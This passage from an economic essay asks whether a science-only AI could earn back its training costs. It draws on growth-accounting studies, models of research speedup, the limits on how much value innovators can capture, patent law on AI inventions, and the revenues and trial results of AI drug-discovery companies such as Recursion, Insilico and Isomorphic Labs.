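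People who argue about these claims tend to treat three questions as one: whether research is valuable (which almost nobody doubts), whether it is the most valuable use of AI, and whether an AI that does not model people could do enough of a researcher's job to earn that value. If research is valuable but not the most valuable use of AI, a science-only AI could still pass the training-cost test, though it would probably fail the investor test.

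### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the laboratory heads in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They start from American labour productivity (output per hour of work), which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, grew by about 0.8% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research paid for by private firms with only about 0.2 percentage points of that.

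Public research makes up about a quarter of all research spending. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that it accounts for a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity, or another 0.2 points. All research therefore contributes about 0.4 points a year, roughly 20% of labour productivity growth. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

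They cite firms' spending as support. Equipment and other capital contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, and American firms spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research. But firms base their spending on the benefits they can keep, so if much of the benefit of research goes to others, we would expect firms to spend little on it even if it were extremely valuable.

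The 20% figure also depends on counting investment in equipment separately from research. Without better inventions, firms would eventually run out of equipment worth buying, because each additional machine of the same kind adds less than the one before. In the standard theory of growth, output per person then stops rising. One can therefore credit research with the investment it makes worthwhile. If capital earns about a third of national income, this raises the contribution of research from 0.4 percentage points to 0.6, or about a third of labour productivity growth.

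Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that could automate research entirely, and was used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. That would at least double the growth rate of American productivity. This concession matters more for a science-only AI than either percentage, because the technology they describe is very close to a successful one, except that it can do every part of a researcher's job.

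### What a dollar of research returns

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, started from costs and benefits instead. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. If *g* is the yearly growth that innovation produces, *r* the discount rate, and *x*/*y* research spending as a share of output, the benefit per dollar is

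(*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*).

They put *g* at 1.8% and research spending at 2.7% of output. With a discount rate of 5%, a year of innovation is worth 36% of a year's output, so each dollar spent on research returns about $13 on average, counting both successes and failures. An additional dollar may return less.

The calculation attributes all growth in income per person to research, which Erdil and Barnett deny. But replacing 1.8% with their 0.4% still gives a return of about $3 per dollar. Research can contribute a small part of growth and still be an excellent investment because countries spend so little on it.

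Jones and Summers give reasons why their baseline may be too high. Inventions take years to spread, many need new equipment before they are useful, and some productivity growth comes from new businesses or practice rather than formal research. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), from a Washington think tank, gives their result as $5 per dollar. Jones and Summers also give reasons why the baseline may be too low. Price statistics miss some improvements in quality, and other countries benefit from American inventions. Output is also a poor measure of health gains. A treatment that gives a retired person ten more healthy years may add almost nothing to measured productivity, though the patient would pay a great deal for it.

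Critics of the Epoch AI essay have made the same point about health, and it weakens any argument that uses growth alone to measure the value of research. It is less helpful to a developer looking for income, because these are returns to society, and how much of them the developer could keep is a separate question.

### Whether research is the best use of AI

Erdil and Barnett compare research with other work using output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. They put the elasticity of labour in the United States at about 0.6 and think this is probably about five times that of research, which would then be about 0.12. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

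But 10% of all labour is far more work than 10% of research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A fairer comparison adds the same number of AI workers to each. If an input with elasticity *e* grows by a factor of *m*, output grows by a factor of *m*ᵉ. The table applies this rule to their figures, assuming that an AI worker is as productive as the average person already doing the work and that laboratories get proportionally more equipment.

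| AI workers added, relative to existing labour | Extra output if they do general work | Extra output if they all do research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% |
| 900% | 298% | 87% |

On these numbers, research is the better use of AI workers while they are scarce. General work overtakes it when AI workers equal about three quarters of existing labour, because research runs into diminishing returns much sooner. The gains from research also take longer to arrive. The essay's conclusion therefore looks right once AI can replace most labour, but it is weaker for the years before that.

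A developer also cares about the size of the market, and the market for general work is 20 times as large whatever the elasticities are. The research market is still large by the standards of AI companies. About two thirds of American research spending goes on staff, according to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). For private firms, that comes to roughly $670 billion a year. If AI replaced a tenth of that work at the same price, its makers would take in $67 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Competition would probably push the price well below a researcher's wage, and part of the $670 billion pays for software development and for dealing with people.

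Timing is another difficulty for a science-only AI. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate much ordinary office work before it can take over research, and they think AI companies will earn more from automating office work than research for the foreseeable future. If so, makers of general assistants would have years of income to spend on better models before a science-only AI could sell its most valuable service.

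Critics reply that research on AI itself may be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers are expensive, their mistakes usually do little damage, and few laws require a person to do the work. AI companies also know the work well and have detailed records of it. Scientific progress depends more on the best ideas than on the average one, so a brilliant but unreliable system could be useful to a researcher long before anyone would let it perform surgery.

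Automated AI research might then speed itself up, as better programs make more and better artificial researchers. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this could go far without more computing power for experiments. They calculate that the process would stall before software became ten times more efficient if ideas and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and equipment are in American manufacturing. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how hard this substitution is in AI research. A science-only AI might do AI research well, since most of it is mathematics and code. But its customers would include the makers of general assistants, so it would help build the systems it was meant to replace. Hubinger had a similar worry about STEM AI.

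### When a few slow tasks hold back the rest

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are sceptical of large gains from automating any one kind of work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats the economy as a set of essential tasks that people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks whose scarcity limits everything else "weak links". The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3, and at any value below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

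Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Half of all labour makes up a third of the economy, and making that free and unlimited would raise output by 18%. If σ were 0.5, the gain from labour would be 50%, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

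This formula leaves out new ideas, which are the main reason to automate research. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a second model, in which automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth rises very slowly, to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

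That exception matters for a policy of building only science-only AI, which would keep people in the human-facing tasks indefinitely, much like a version of the model in which machines never take over 3% of tasks. When machines improve slowly, this restriction makes almost no difference for about 75 years, because people still do many other tasks. When machines improve quickly, the restriction prevents the explosion, and growth eventually falls back towards the slow rate at which people get better at their work. The economic cost of the restriction therefore depends heavily on how fast unrestricted AI would have improved.

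The model is preliminary, and its estimates of how many tasks machines have taken over came from ChatGPT. Its results have also changed a good deal. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, had no fast scenario, and estimated a 19% gain in income by 2060. By July, growth in the fastest scenario reached 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to whether people see weak links as a serious limit.

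The January draft includes historical evidence about income from computers. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Computers became so cheap that users spent a smaller share of their money on them while using far more. The same could happen to scientific reasoning. If AI made it abundant, much of the money could go to laboratories, clinical trials and whatever else remained scarce.

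### How much of a researcher's job is left

Few research jobs consist only of reasoning. Erdil and Barnett took O\*NET's list of tasks for medical scientists and guessed which an AI could do with language, logic and mathematics alone. The last column below applies the loose threshold used earlier for the mechanical engineer.

| Task | Importance | Reasoning alone enough? | Human-facing, loose threshold? |
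|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | No | No |
| Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No | No |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No | Yes |
| Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | 87 | No | No |
| Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes | No |
| Develop methods and instruments, and present findings | 78 | No | Yes |
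| Teach medical and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes | Yes |
| Study human and animal health | 77 | No | No |
| Write articles for scientific journals | 75 | Yes | No |
| Write grant applications | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate the causes and spread of disease | 73 | No | No |
| Use laboratory equipment | 70 | No | No |
| Confer with health departments and industry | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| Advise physicians and other researchers | 60 | Yes | Yes |

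Reasoning alone is enough for six of the fourteen tasks, but five of those six are writing, teaching or advising. Weighted by importance, the six make up 40% of the job. Without the human-facing ones, only the tasks involving doses and journal articles remain, and they make up 14%. The articles are doubtful too, because an author has to anticipate objections from referees and readers.

The table probably makes a science-only AI look worse than it is, because it counts each task as all or nothing. Planning a study, for example, takes a lot of reasoning about biology, which such an AI could help with even if someone else had to direct the staff. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. They concluded that much research needs more than reasoning. By late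 2026, however, agents such as Claude Cowork could operate applications, so AI could do at least some of the computer work.

Benjamin Jones offers a way to turn such shares into a limit on the speed of research. In his model the gain depends on how many research tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly a slow task holds up the others. An earlier study that he co-wrote estimated this last effect in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and in the median field it was about as strong as in Amdahl's law. If machines become infinitely good at their tasks and people keep a share ρ of those they do now, research speeds up by a factor of at most

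1 / [ρ(1 − *s*)]²,

where *s* is the share of research spending that does not go on staff, about a third. The square is there because a laboratory can move the money it saves on automated tasks to the slow ones. If people keep three quarters of their tasks, research becomes at most four times faster. If they keep a tenth, the limit is 225 times. A tenfold increase requires machines to take over about half.

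If we treat the importance scores as shares of a medical scientist's work, a general AI that did all six reasoning tasks could speed up research by a factor of at most 6.3, and a science-only AI by about 3.1. These limits assume that microscopes, centrifuges and buildings also become infinitely productive. If half of that non-staff spending stays as it is, the limits fall to about 3.1 and 1.8. Restricting AI to science would give up much of the possible speedup, but even a modest gain could be worth having. Jones notes that raising yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years. At 1.8% they would be about 15 times richer. However, speeding up one field would raise overall growth by much less, because slow fields hold back the economy as slow tasks hold back a laboratory.

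The limits are much higher if AI and robots can eventually do everything in research except the human-facing work. The mechanical engineer's share of such work was 11% under the strict threshold, which would allow research to go up to about 196 times faster, and 43% under the loose one, which would allow up to about 12 times. The ban on modelling people would then be the main constraint, but even the lower limit is above a tenfold increase. For now, laboratory work limits medical research more than the ban does, and it would also limit a general assistant.

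Somebody also has to choose the problem. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A general assistant might gradually take over some of those decisions. A science-only AI could judge whether a hypothesis was likely to be true, but it would know little about which answers people wanted, so its customers would have to keep enough scientists to direct it. They might not mind much if a few people could direct a great deal of automated work.

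The effect would vary greatly by field. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps modest ones where experiments take up much of the effort, as in drug development and particle physics. AlphaFold made one important step of drug design vastly faster but didn't speed up the whole process much. Of the fields where a science-only AI could speed up research most, software is the one with a large market, since pure mathematics has few commercial buyers.

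## Estimating how much of a discovery's value its developer can keep

Benjamin Jones and Summers calculated that each dollar spent on research returns about $13 to society, or perhaps $5 after corrections. A developer has to pay for training out of the part of that return it receives as income. The size of that part depends mainly on how easily others can copy a discovery and on what the developer sells.

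### Why knowledge is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, gives the classic explanation of why it is hard to profit from selling information. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no reason to pay. If he does pay, he can reproduce it at almost no cost, so the seller's monopoly may end with the first sale. A discoverer can avoid both problems by keeping the information secret and using it alone, but may be badly placed to do so, like an AI developer that finds a better battery material but has no battery factory.

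Patents let a developer keep only part of a discovery's value. In Arrow's example, someone finds through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But a second researcher who reads the result and tries related metals has also used the information, and Arrow thought no workable law could make him pay for it. He therefore expected basic research to earn the least, because its results serve mostly as material for more research. This is a problem for a science-only AI, since theories and proofs are what it could most easily produce without a laboratory.

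Even with a perfect patent, an inventor can charge only so much, because manufacturers can go back to the old method. Suppose a part costs $10 to make and an invention cuts the cost to $8. The inventor can charge at most the $2 saved on each part. If the invention cuts the cost to $1, the inventor could charge $9, but might earn more by charging $5, since customers would then pay $6 instead of $10 and buy far more parts. Arrow concluded that inventors tend to keep a smaller share of the benefit from radical inventions than from modest ones. He also showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist's new profits replace its old ones. A drug company that already sells a profitable treatment may therefore offer little for a better one.

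Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, disputes the claim that buyers cannot judge information before they have it. He argues that buyers can often tell beforehand whether information would be relevant, and are unsure only whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it honestly. A drug company, for example, can estimate what a molecule that blocks a particular protein would be worth before anyone has found one, and can promise to pay if a candidate passes a laboratory test. So Arrow's paradox is weakest for problems whose solutions can be tested, which are also the problems that best suit a science-only AI. Others could still copy the discovery after the sale.

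A developer can avoid the paradox by selling access to its model instead of the discoveries. A customer who tries the model for a week still has to pay for the next week, because the model stays on the developer's computers. The customer then keeps most of the value of any discovery made with the model.

### How much innovators have kept

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tried to measure the share for the whole American economy. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) uses "Schumpeterian profits", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, for the profits that firms make by holding on to the returns from innovation. When productivity grows faster, profit margins should widen if innovators keep most of the gain from cheaper production, and prices should fall if they keep little. In a 2004 version of the paper, using 1948–2001 data on American business outside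 farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7% of the gain. He judged that competition then reduces their profits by about 20% a year. By his estimate, they keep about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its whole life.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified form. Let α be the share that innovators keep at first, λ the yearly rate at which it fades, and ρ the discount rate minus the growth rate of the economy. The share they keep over the innovation's life is then

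αρ / (ρ + λ).

With α at 7% and λ at 20%, the innovator keeps 2.2% of the value if ρ is about 9%. The share falls to 1.4% if ρ is 5%, because a lower ρ gives more weight to later benefits, and society's benefits continue long after the innovator's profits have gone.

The 2.2% is probably what companies kept after paying for their research, because accounts in those years deducted research spending before arriving at profit. If it were the share before that deduction, and Jones and Summers are even roughly right that each dollar of research produces $13 of social value, companies would have earned only 29 cents for each dollar spent and would have given up research long ago. A developer that wants to know whether it can cover its training costs needs the larger figure, before the deduction. Nordhaus's estimate also covers all productivity growth, including improvements in management that nobody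 could have owned.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) looked at individual American companies instead. One firm's research can help others that use similar technology, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products. The paper separated these effects by measuring how much firms overlapped in their patents and in their sales, and used changes in federal and state tax incentives to identify what the research itself had caused. It found that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own.

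*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. It estimated the return on additional research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the original work. The firm's return was therefore about 24% of society's, down from 38%.

Most of that 24% does not come from anything new. In their calculation the median firm's yearly output is 2.345 times its accumulated research. A 1% increase in that research raises the firm's own output by 0.015% and, through spillovers, adds another 0.231% elsewhere. It also wins business from rivals, which they count as worth 0.043%. The two returns are

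society: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

the firm: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%.

About ten points of the firm's 13.6-point return come from sales taken from rivals. The remaining 3.5 or so equal 6% of the return to society. A developer can cover its costs with sales taken from rivals, but the developer of a science-only AI would have to take them from general assistants that may be just as good at science.

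The formulas treat all firms as equally large and equally connected, and the sample includes only listed companies that patent. The formulas also measure output by sales, which leaves out benefits that customers don't pay for, such as extra years of life, so the 24% is probably too high as a share of a discovery's total value. But Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefits others less, because these firms work in technical niches. A specialist developer might therefore lose less to imitators than a large laboratory would.

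The share a developer can keep varies greatly by field. A drug patent can cover an exact molecule, and a rival who changes the molecule has to run new clinical trials. Even without a patent, American law delays generic copies of a drug with a new active ingredient for about five years after approval, and close copies of biological drugs for twelve. A theorem cannot be patented, and anyone can use it once it is published. New materials probably fall in between, since a competitor can buy a sample, analyse it and look for a close variant that the patent does not cover.

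### Five ways to charge

A developer that sells to drug or materials companies keeps only part of the value those companies keep from a discovery. How much it keeps depends on how it charges.

| What the developer sells | Who pays if the research fails | When the money arrives | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, by seat or by token | The customer | Almost at once | The price of rival models |
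| Results, for a fee each | The developer | Months to a few years | The cost of getting the same result another way |
| A share in success, through milestones and royalties | Both | Years for milestones, often more than ten for royalties | The customer's other options and its own spending on development |
| Discoveries that it owns and licenses | The developer | Usually years | The strength of the patent |
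| Its own products | The developer | 10 to 15 years for a drug | What final buyers will pay, and competing products |

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling tokens, and a science-only developer would probably start the same way. Its income would then depend on how much research its customers did, regardless of whether they found anything.

A fee per result works best when both sides can agree in advance on how to test the result. It exposes the developer to adverse selection, as in insurance, because customers know more than the developer about which problems are hard. They can solve the easy ones with a cheap model that charges by the token and send the developer the ones that everyone else has failed to solve.

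Milestones are payments due when a project reaches an agreed stage, such as the first trial in patients, and royalties are a percentage of sales. Contracts built on these payments guarantee much less than their headline totals. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, signed two deals in 2024 with $82.5 million up front and up to $2.9 billion in later payments, so less than 3% of the total was guaranteed. Isomorphic now plans to develop some drugs itself, which would let it keep more of the income but require it to pay for the trials.

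Arrow noted that payment by results exposes inventors to large risks that they can insure against only in part, since insurance against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. He thought the best protection was for a large corporation to run many projects, each small compared with its income. The maker of a general assistant could do that more easily than a new company whose sole product was a science-only AI.

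### What DeepMind gave away with AlphaFold

AlphaFold shows how quickly competition can push down the price of access. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also opened a free database of predicted protein structures, which grew from about 350,000 entries to more than 200 million a year later. DeepMind at first restricted the trained model to non-commercial use, but it lifted that restriction in January 2022, so drug companies could then use the whole system without paying.

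DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic Labs and announced in May 2024. The new version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, so it is more useful to industry. DeepMind published a paper without the code and offered a free website for non-commercial research, with a daily limit. After scientists complained, it released the code that November, again only for non-commercial use, and agreed to supply the trained model to academics on request. Isomorphic kept commercial use for itself, and the terms also forbid anyone to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

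That advantage did not last long, because other groups had built similar systems from the published description before the end of 2024. One of these, Boltz-1 from MIT researchers, came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy in its makers' own tests, and companies could use it for free. These groups had done what Arrow's second researcher did with the heat-resistant metal. A developer that publishes its methods can probably sell access at a high price for months rather than decades. Secrecy might extend that period but would make the results harder for scientists to check.

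### Who can own an invention made with AI

Patent law makes it hard for a developer to claim what its customers discover. Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on two inventions that he attributed to an AI system called DABUS, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. The newer guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the usual test of whether a person conceived the invention, which requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

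The European Patent Office also rejected DABUS as an inventor. Its Legal Board of Appeal held in 2021 that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. But the office does not check whether the person named made the invention, and the board knew of no case that would stop the user or owner of an AI system from naming himself as the inventor. Others can still challenge his right to the patent in national courts.

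A developer has to obtain any share of what customers discover with its model by contract, because building the model does not make its staff the inventors. If the AI does nearly all the work, a scientist who only set the problem may not have conceived the answer, in which case nobody could validly patent it in the United States. Automating more of the research therefore makes it less certain that anyone will own the results. Drug companies face less risk than most, because their chemists usually select and modify the candidates and the law delays copies even of unpatented drugs.

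### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer predicted that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, developers would add licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based prices to their existing subscriptions and usage fees (Friar 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). The Information reported that at Davos she suggested OpenAI might take a licence to a drug discovered with its technology.

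Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, the OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil replied that Friar had been referring to interest from large organisations. He said that any such arrangement would be a special agreement with a company, and that OpenAI was not making such agreements at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reported that in early February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug maker's AI costs in return for a royalty, but had no such partnerships.

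Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compared the proposal to offering a novelist a free word processor for a share of the royalties. He wrote that drugs designed with AI do better than others in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, so trials delay new medicines more than the search for candidates does. This is a strong objection to charging royalties for software that customers can replace, but a weaker one to Altman's suggestion that OpenAI might invest in research that needs a great deal of capital. A drug company has little reason to share its sales revenue with a software supplier, but it might share it with an investor who pays for the trials.

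OpenAI's later moves look more like ordinary sales of tools. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to business customers including Amgen and Moderna, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026). A partnership with Novo Nordisk covers research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and a science-only AI could not do all of that work. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* mentioned Friar's licensing idea, but neither company responded to its request for comment. OpenAI's contracts with these drug companies may contain unannounced terms. In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software coordinates drug development. In November the law firm Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026) still listed the division of intellectual property as a question that older kinds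 of research partnership do not settle.

### Following a $100 billion discovery to the developer

Suppose an AI helps find ten drug candidates and one reaches the market, in line with the success rate of about 10% that Inc. Russia gives for clinical development. The drug goes on sale after 12 years, within the 10 to 15 years that OpenAI gives as the average time from finding a drug target to American approval. At launch, its future benefits to society are worth $100 billion and its future sales are worth $20 billion. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the benefits are worth $31.9 billion today.

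The developer could charge in one of three ways:

- For access, customers pay $10 million per candidate, on average a year from now.
- Under a royalty contract, they pay $10 million per candidate immediately, $300 million in milestones for the successful drug after about eight years, and 5% of its sales.
- If the developer sells the drug itself, it keeps $12 billion of the sales after manufacturing and marketing, but spends $200 million per candidate on trials, on average six years from now.

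These prices are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the AI.

| | Before discounting for delay | Worth today at 10% a year | Worth today at 20% a year | Share of the benefit to society (at 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $100 million | $91 million | $83 million | 0.3% |
| Milestones and royalties | $1.4 billion | $559 million | $282 million | 1.8% |
| Own product | $10 billion | $2.7 billion | $676 million | 8.5% |

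Selling the drug brings in the most even at a discount rate of 20%, which investors in a risky new company might well demand, but the developer could easily lose money. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance, all ten will fail about 35% of the time, and the developer will have spent $2 billion on trials, or $1.1 billion in today's money, with nothing to sell. Under the royalty contract, it would still have the first $100 million.

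At a 10% discount rate, a developer with a $2 billion training bill could cover it with one successful drug of its own, or with about four under royalty contracts. If it sold only access, it would need customers for about 220 candidates. That may be the easiest of the three options, because the customers would pay even if every candidate failed. But a developer that sells only access gains nothing from making a more important discovery. If the drug were worth $1 trillion to society and its sales rose in proportion, the present value of the royalty contract would rise from $559 million to $3.4 billion, while the income from access would stay at $91 million.

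## Checking the estimates against AI drug and materials companies

The $100 billion example uses invented prices, but there are real prices in the contracts and accounts of several companies that already sell drug candidates AI helped to find. Most of these companies have spent far more than they have earned. Insilico Medicine made a profit in the first half of 2026, mainly because larger drug companies paid it for early rights to its molecules. Insilico and its rivals Recursion, BenevolentAI and Isomorphic Labs have not yet brought a drug of their own design to market. Companies that use AI to look for new materials have even less income.

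### What the drug companies have earned

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, photographs human cells after switching off genes or adding chemicals, and trains AI to recognise changes that resemble a disease or its reversal. In November 2024 it acquired Exscientia, a British company that designed molecules with AI. Recursion's revenue that year was $58.8 million and its net loss was $463.7 million. Recursion (2025) reported that partners had paid it just over $500 million in total since it began. It expects to spend nearly $375 million in cash on its operations in 2026, so those payments would cover about 16 months of that spending.

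Recursion's largest deal shows how slowly the later payments arrive. In December 2021 Roche and its subsidiary Genentech paid $150 million up front, in a contract that could bring Recursion up to $12 billion. By August 2026 they had paid a little over $216 million (MarketBeat, *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*), which is 1.8% of the maximum. One payment of $30 million was for a map of how each gene affects a type of immune cell in the brain. Genentech did not choose its first neuroscience target from the work until summer 2026 (Recursion, 2026). Recursion had grown more than a trillion nerve cells for the project, so Roche was paying for laboratory data as well as AI.

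Recursion has also dropped several drugs. In 2025 it stopped developing REC-994, for a rare disorder of blood vessels in the brain, because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit. REC-617, a cancer drug from Exscientia that 29 patients had received by September 2025, was not among the five programmes Recursion listed in November 2026. Exscientia's DSP-1181, which its makers promoted in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did not advance beyond its first trial.

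BenevolentAI, in London, did worse. It raised about €225 million when it listed in Amsterdam in 2022, at a valuation of about €1.5 billion. In 2023 its eczema cream proved safe in a trial of 91 patients but did not relieve itching or inflammation, and the company cut about half its staff. Its revenue that year was about £7 million. It left the stock exchange in 2025 and merged with a private company. BenevolentAI's best-known success came in early 2020, when its software helped to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. American regulators later approved that use, but the sales went to Eli Lilly, which already owned the drug.

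Insilico, the exception, made a net profit of $35.5 million on revenue of $106.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to Insilico Medicine's *Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue* (2026). Revenue was nearly four times that of a year earlier, mainly because partners made large up-front payments. Insilico has to keep signing new deals to repeat that. It also sells its drug discovery software to other companies, but this brought in only $2.7 million, about 2.5% of revenue. In the earlier example, access to a model was also worth much less than a share in the drugs.

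Isomorphic has raised the most money and reported the least revenue in its public accounts. It had no turnover in 2023 and lost £60 million, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). In 2024 it received £182 million from a holding company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that the company has since raised $600 million, $2.1 billion and $5 billion in three rounds, a total of $7.7 billion. The up-front payments it has disclosed, from Lilly and Novartis, are about 1% of that total. Johnson & Johnson and MSD have since signed deals for undisclosed sums.

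The table separates the money that partners pay at or soon after signing from the total that companies announce.

| Developer and partner | Year | Paid at or soon after signing | Announced maximum | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly | 2024 | $45 million | $1.75 billion | 2.6% |
| Isomorphic and Novartis | 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.24 billion | 3.0% |
| Insilico and Servier | 2026 | $32 million | $888 million | 3.6% |
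| Insilico and Lilly | 2026 | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
| Insilico and Takeda | 2026 | about $60 million | about $600 million | 10% |

The Servier and Takeda figures include milestones due soon after signing, so the guaranteed amounts are smaller. The five early payments add up to about $290 million, or 4% of the announced total. That would pay for about a seventh of the $2 billion training cost used in earlier examples.

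Insilico covered its costs for half a year by designing drugs with AI that is much cheaper than the leading models. One scientific model it built with Liquid AI, a maker of small models, has only 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Insilico's profit therefore doesn't show that a science-only AI could pass the training-cost test, which requires a system on the scale of the leading models.

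### How well the drugs work in patients

New drugs normally pass through three phases of trials. Phase I tests safety and dose, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests whether it works in a larger group, usually over a longer time.

Insilico's rentosertib has gone furthest of the drugs these four companies designed. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase IIa trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

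The trial mainly tested safety. About 71% of the placebo group had at least one adverse event, compared with 72% to 83% of patients in the groups on the drug. The trial also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. On average, this rose by 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 on placebo.

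The gap of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it were real, but chance could explain it. If we treat the two groups as independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −11 to +248 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico has since begun a 52-week Phase III trial, again with a placebo group. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, as expecting approval three to four years after its start "under favorable conditions".

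Recursion's most advanced drug, REC-4881, is being tested for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which the gut grows hundreds of polyps that can turn cancerous. Takeda had already made the molecule, and Recursion's AI suggested the new use. Recursion (2026) reports that polyps shrank or became fewer in 13 of 15 patients after 12 weeks, with a median reduction of 47%. Twelve weeks after treatment stopped, 11 of 13 patients still had fewer or smaller polyps than at the start. Four of 26 patients had severe side effects. The trial has no placebo group, but a drop of that size in so many patients is hard to dismiss. Recursion hopes to start a trial in the second half of 2027 that would support an application for approval.

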